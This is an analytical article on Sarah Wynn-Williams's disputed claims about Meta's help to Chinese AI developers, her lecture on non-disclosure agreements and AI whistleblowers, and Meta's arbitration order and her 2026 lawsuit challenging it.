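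The briefings plausibly took place, and Wynn-Williams was well placed to hear of them, but it is less clear how much they helped. She lists networking equipment, servers with graphics processors, storage and rack designs. Facebook was already publishing designs of this kind through its Open Compute Project, which she said has five Chinese member companies. Engineers who explain a published design in person help the listener, but they reveal less than her word "sinister" suggests. AI in those years was also mostly about recognising images. Meta released the first Llama model in 2023, more than five years after she left, so she has no inside knowledge of it.

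Her claim about DeepSeek is wrong as she stated it. According to the company's technical reports, its engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion and uses them all. DeepSeek then made R1, the model that caused alarm in January 2025, by training V3 further to reason.

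Her footnote, which cites an Amazon article about deploying "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models", helps explain the mistake. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples and six smaller models, two based on Llama and four on Qwen. The Llama versions are American models trained to imitate R1, a Chinese one, which is nearly the reverse of her argument.

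Her only support for the claim about Qwen 3 is the same footnote, which cites a source whose title does not mention Qwen. According to its technical report, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and used earlier Qwen models to help prepare the data. She also wrote that the Chinese models need about a tenth of the computing power needed to "run" Llama. That ratio is about right for training DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 2.8 million hours of processor time, compared with about 31 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. However, the computing power used to train a model is different from the computing power needed to run it.

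A weaker version of her claim is true, because Meta gave Chinese developers a useful start, as it did everyone else who downloaded its models. DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed Llama's design, and Alibaba's first Qwen models adapted it too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Llama. Researchers with links to China's army had also adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work, which supports her worries better than DeepSeek does. But this evidence doesn't support her statement that the Chinese models "would not be possible" without Llama, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had the staff and computing power to train their own models and could learn from other published designs.

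Without that claim, she cannot show that Meta caused the United States to lose its lead, but she can still challenge Meta's credibility. At the hearing she told Senator Amy Klobuchar that Meta argues against regulation by warning lawmakers that China would win. If Facebook did offer to help China do without Cisco and IBM, lawmakers have good reason to distrust that warning, regardless of who built DeepSeek.

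She also suggested a motive, saying that a strong Chinese open model could help Meta by letting it present itself as the American alternative. She offered no document to support this speculation about strategy. Hawley went further and said that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on Llama itself. She did not correct him, although she had no way of knowing whether his claim was true.

### The Orwell lecture

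On 26 November 2026 Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture at the Southbank Centre in London. She could not discuss Facebook, so she spoke about silence. She began with the "memory hole" in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the slot into which officials drop inconvenient documents for burning. She said that today "you don't need a Ministry of Truth to make a memory hole", because an employment contract is enough. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* quotes her description of a dispute over such a contract as "one person against a building full of lawyers".

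She then discussed people inside technology companies who learn things that terrify them. In Maitlis's account of the argument, a company may reasonably stop its staff from leaking commercially critical data, but it is still an open question whether staff may warn the public of something they believe threatens humanity's existence. Maitlis applies the question to staff at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

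Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that Google DeepMind staff in London complained that legally binding restrictions kept them from speaking publicly about AI. The next day Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, described how Sofia Liguori broke a non-disclosure agreement to talk about Google's AI work and Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Breese credits Liguori's resignation with making Google reverse its policy on silencing former staff. Grassley had said at Wynn-Williams's hearing that he was working on a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

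Two days before the lecture, the British government announced limits on non-disclosure agreements, which will take effect in January 2027. Victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed one. In new agreements between workers and employers, confidentiality clauses will be void if they would silence someone who has experienced or seen harassment at work. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), includes no protection for an engineer worried about an AI model. The workplace rule also does not apply to older contracts, so it would not have helped someone who signed in 2017, as Wynn-Williams did in the United States.

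British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. An AI researcher could use this to go to a regulator. It is much less help to a researcher who wants to go to the press, because the worker must not be acting for personal gain, a condition that the author of a bestseller could struggle to meet. It is also hard to show that a disaster is "likely" when experts disagree about it.

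There is a serious case for contracts that keep people quiet. An AI company holds model weights, users' private conversations and details of security flaws, and the public is safer if departing staff cannot publish them. This argument should matter more to Wynn-Williams than to most, since her complaint about Facebook and China is that the company gave away technical knowledge. In a settlement, an employer may also pay more to someone who agrees to end the dispute quietly, and some employees want that privacy too. If Parliament voided old agreements as well as new ones, more people could speak, but employers would lose the benefit of agreements they had already paid for.

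Most of these reasons support keeping particular information secret, but they offer much less support for a non-disparagement clause like hers. Lawmakers could continue to protect trade secrets and security details while voiding any promise not to criticise a company over a danger to the public. The difficult cases would be those where an AI researcher cannot explain the danger without revealing how the model works. In those cases, a regulator with the expertise to understand a private warning would be more useful than a right to talk to the newspapers.

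## The order barring her from criticising Meta, and her lawsuit against it

When Meta learned about Wynn-Williams's book in March 2025, it filed for arbitration to enforce her promise not to criticise it, and five days later it obtained an order against her. There is no sign that it had tried to enforce the promise earlier. The order came from an arbitrator, a private decision-maker who settles disputes in place of a court under the parties' contract.

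### How Meta got the order

Macmillan, whose imprint Flatiron Books published *Careless People*, announced the book on 5 March 2025. The next day Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher that the book might contain false statements and raised the possibility of a defamation claim. According to Wynn-Williams's *Complaint*, the letter did not mention her severance agreement. On 7 March Meta filed an arbitration claim under that agreement against Wynn-Williams, Macmillan and Flatiron, and asked for an emergency order to stop the book from coming out.

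Emergency arbitrator Nicholas Gowen held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book went on sale in the United States. Wynn-Williams did not attend, but Macmillan did and argued that the arbitration agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025).

Wynn-Williams accuses Meta of trying to keep her away from the hearing. By her account, it sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old employment records, although it had her personal email address and her website listed another. Once it had the order, it emailed a copy to her personal address and had another delivered by hand to her London home. The difference looks bad, and Meta should explain it. But her lawyers do not say outright that she was unaware of the hearing, and her publisher attended, so she may have heard about it some other way.

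### What the order says

Gowen issued the interim award on 12 March. It forbids Wynn-Williams to:

- make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental" comments about Meta, its people, its products, its business or her departure
- promote the book "on a book tour or otherwise"
- publish or distribute the book, as far as she controls that
- repeat or amplify her earlier criticisms.

She must also retract those criticisms where she can. The order also covers her lawyers. Gowen decided he had no power over Macmillan or Flatiron because neither had signed the severance agreement. He therefore could not stop the book. Fortune (2025) quotes Macmillan as promising to "absolutely continue to support and promote" it.

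Gowen gave very little reasoning. As quoted by KQED, he found that Meta had shown "a likelihood of success" on its claim that she had broken the non-disparagement clause, and that it would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". This is the usual kind of test for a temporary order, and meeting it does not settle whether she broke the agreement. Gowen did not decide whether the book is true, and did not need to, because the order applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false".

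Meta has described the ruling as if it had decided both questions. The day it came out, the company's spokesman, Stone, posted that it "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published". Gowen had not found anything in the book false, and he had left it on sale. When she sued in June 2026, Meta said, according to Fortune (2026), that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. This is closer to the truth, but Gowen had ruled only that it probably did.

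Her lawyers also exaggerate the ban on criticism, describing it as "without limitation" in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026). The order's text, quoted in the complaint, makes an exception for comments that two sections of the severance agreement allow.

She asked Gowen to lift the order on 18 March, and he refused on 31 March, nine days before she testified to the Senate. He also suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they might repeat her allegations in public. The two sides then paused the arbitration to try mediation, which evidently failed. A second arbitrator is now in charge of the main case.

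### Her income and the book's sales

Maitlis's column accuses Meta of using "Orwellian tactics to erase [Wynn-Williams] altogether". The book nevertheless reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list, and the motion lists Meta's "controversial effort to silence it" as one reason for the attention the book received.

Wynn-Williams has probably lost a good deal of other work because of the order. She says she has turned down more than 200 invitations to speak about the book, as well as interviews with CNN, The New York Times and others. Some organisers also withdrew paid work unrelated to Meta. Her lawyers give no total for the lost income. They also claim lost royalties, saying Macmillan cut back its publicity because she could not take part. That will be harder to prove, since the dispute itself brought the book a great deal of publicity.

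### Silence at the Hay Festival

The order does not define "promoting". In early 2026 Wynn-Williams spoke at several British events about AI, digital warfare and internet regulation. She says she told the organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or the book, and that she discussed neither. On 5 March Meta complained to the arbitrator of "flagrant violations", because other people had mentioned the book or held up copies, and publicity for the events had featured it.

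One of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs, which Wynn-Williams's side calls surveillance. Attending a public talk to check whether the speaker is obeying an order is a fairly ordinary way to gather evidence. Meta later asked the arbitrator to make her hand over a list of her future appearances, which is much more intrusive.

On 12 March the arbitrator confirmed that she could speak about her areas of expertise. On 22 April he gave a stricter warning, which her lawyers describe differently in two documents they filed on the same day. According to the complaint, she would probably break the order by attending an event if she knows, or should know, either that it will sell her book or that her presence will encourage sales. According to the motion, both must be true. If the complaint is right, she could break the order at an event with no books for sale. Her lawyers asked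 how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, but he said the question was too fact-specific for him to give more guidance.

She was due to appear at the festival on 31 May with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the academic Tim Wu to discuss technology and public policy. Her lawyers asked the festival not to sell the book, and it agreed. She sat through the discussion in silence. The other panellists criticised the effort to silence her, and the audience gave her a standing ovation. On 12 June Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen.

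Meta told the BBC that this was "an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone". That is a poor defence, since Meta had asked for the order and was seeking penalties under it. But nobody had ordered her to say nothing at Hay, and the arbitrator had told her she could talk about technology policy. In her complaint, she says that she kept quiet partly in protest and that she was afraid. Her fear was reasonable, because Meta had already objected to her appearing with Cadwalladr and Wu on the grounds that they were its critics.

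Meta has a point about publicity, since a silent author on a festival stage may sell more books than a talkative one. But if drawing attention to herself counts as promotion, Wynn-Williams could break the order by speaking, staying silent or cancelling an appearance. A workable order would list what she may not do, such as signings, readings and interviews about the book. By her account, she asked both Meta and the arbitrator for clearer guidance and got none.

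### What Meta wants her to pay

Meta is asking for money under both the severance agreement and the order. In its main claim, it wants $50,000 for each time she broke the non-disparagement clause, plus other damages and her earnings from any book sales that resulted. In an application of 27 March 2026, it asked for $1,500 for each time she broke the order, plus its legal fees and her income from the events. When she sued in June, the arbitrator had not ordered her to pay either sum. He had put off ruling on the application until the full hearing, which he planned for October.

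The $50,000 claims are the greater danger to Wynn-Williams, and their total depends on how the arbitrator counts breaches. He could treat the whole book as one breach, or count each critical passage or interview separately. Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the $780,000 Meta says it paid her in 2017.

### The lawsuit and the First Amendment

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in case 3:26-cv-06341. She wants the court to cancel the order, stop the arbitration, declare the severance agreement unenforceable and award her damages. She also wants the court to stop Meta from enforcing similar clauses against other current and former employees. According to Selendy Gay, those employees are watching the case. Law360 reports that Meta's general response is that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted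 the payout.

She argues under the First Amendment that the order is a prior restraint, meaning it forbids speech before anyone has properly decided that the speech is unlawful. American courts very rarely allow such restraints. The obvious objection is that the First Amendment restricts the government, and Meta is a private company enforcing a private contract.

Wynn-Williams replies that an arbitrator cannot enforce his own orders, so Meta would eventually need a court, which is part of the government, to enforce this one. She cites *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements that kept Black people from living in certain houses. She also points out that the severance agreement adopts rules under which an arbitrator may grant only what a court could. If no judge could have made this order, Gowen exceeded his powers,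 which is one of the few reasons a court can cancel an arbitrator's decision.

The argument about Gowen's powers is the better one, because courts have seldom extended *Shelley* beyond racial discrimination. People can also sign away some of their freedom to speak. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a damages claim after they broke a promise not to name a source. Wynn-Williams answers that people must give up this right knowingly and voluntarily, and that no tribunal has decided whether she did. *Cohen* was also about damages, not an order against future speech, but it suggests that Meta could keep pursuing the $50,000 claims even if the court cancelled the order.

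Her objections to the order's wording are stronger. The order bans promoting the book even in ways that disparage nobody, and the arbitrator would not say how it applied to a particular event that both sides had described to him in detail. A judge could accept these criticisms without rejecting the whole contract. In *Comedy Club v. Improv West Associates* (2009), a federal appeals court cancelled parts of an arbitrator's order, including a part that covered people outside the agreement.

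### The law on forced arbitration

The Ending Forced Arbitration Act, which Congress passed in 2022, lets someone who alleges sexual harassment refuse to arbitrate a case that "relates to" the harassment dispute, even if she earlier agreed to arbitration. A court must decide whether the Act applies. The argument that it does could help Wynn-Williams most, because if it succeeded, Meta would have to bring its claims in open court or drop them.

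Meta's claim is about disparagement, and much of the book concerns subjects other than harassment, such as China and Myanmar. Wynn-Williams answers that the book also describes Kaplan's alleged harassment, and that courts read "relates to" broadly. In *Polen v. API Group*, a court applied the similar rule on sexual assault to a woman who said she lost her job after telling her supervisor that she needed time off to move away from an abusive former partner, who later assaulted her.

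Timing is a harder problem, because the Act covers only arbitration agreements signed before the dispute arose, and only disputes that arose after it became law. The alleged harassment came before she signed in September 2017, and Facebook had already investigated Kaplan by then. She argues that a dispute begins only when one side makes a claim and the other resists it, which did not happen until March 2025. Her reluctance to complain in 2016 and 2017 supports that argument. However, her lawsuit also alleges that Facebook dismissed her for "reporting that discrimination and harassment". If she did report it, Meta can argue that the dispute had already begun.

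### Duress and the unpaid expenses

Wynn-Williams says she had no real choice about signing. She points to her lost shares and her need for health insurance, and says Facebook was also sponsoring her application for US citizenship, which her husband's permanent residency depended on.

The plain objection to her lawsuit is that she took $780,000. Many people are under financial pressure just after losing a job, and that alone does not cancel the contracts they sign. She also waited almost nine years to ask a court to cancel hers. Under California law, someone who wants to undo a contract is generally expected to act promptly once free of the pressure and to offer back what they received. Her complaint does not mention any such offer.

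The disputed expenses are the strongest part of this argument, since withholding money already owed would be more clearly wrongful than offering severance on harsh terms. She argues separately that Facebook's failure to repay most of the expenses was a serious breach that released her from her own promises. Meta could ask why she did not sue for the money at the time, but it would still have to explain why it did not pay.

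### California law and Meta's own statements

California's Silenced No More Act makes a term in a departing employee's agreement unenforceable if it stops the employee from disclosing unlawful acts at work. The Act took effect in January 2022, more than four years after Wynn-Williams signed her agreement, and courts do not normally apply a new law to an old contract unless legislators clearly intended it. Even if the Act applied, it would protect what she says about harassment much better than what she says about China. She also argues that the clause breaks federal labour law. A 2024 ruling against a similar Meta clause supports that argument, but she would first have to show that she was not a supervisor.

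Her remaining argument is that Meta publicly gave up the right to enforce these clauses. In November 2018 Lori Goler, who ran its personnel department, announced that the company would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, calling this "the right thing to do". In 2022 its board told shareholders that Meta did "not require our personnel to enter into employment agreements" with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. A court can hold a company to a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result.

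Neither statement clearly covers her. Goler was talking about employees' harassment claims, whereas this is Meta's claim over a book. The board was describing employment agreements and did not mention severance agreements or promises people had already made. Yet according to the motion, Meta promised that it "would not enforce non-disparagement clauses in any circumstances", which goes well beyond the board's words.

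Wynn-Williams was also unusually well placed to notice the gap, because she is a lawyer and had helped organise the shareholder proposal on this subject that the board was responding to. Still, few shareholders would have guessed from the board's statement that Meta would put non-disparagement clauses in its agreements with the staff it laid off later that year.

### Where the case stands

On 17 July 2026 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, accusing Meta of trying to destroy Wynn-Williams through "lawfare", the use of legal proceedings as a weapon (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). The letter puts political pressure on Meta but does not affect the legal questions.

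A federal judge heard arguments on 20 August about whether to cancel the order. A news search on 5 December 2026 found no ruling. It is also unclear whether the full arbitration hearing went ahead in October.

The order was apparently still in force on 27 November, the day after her Orwell Lecture, when The Guardian published an essay by Wynn-Williams about living under it. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes her as writing, "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them." She also wrote that she was scared, and imagined how people would react if she were "ultimately crushed and bankrupted". Her wording suggests she did not yet know what, if anything, she would have to pay.
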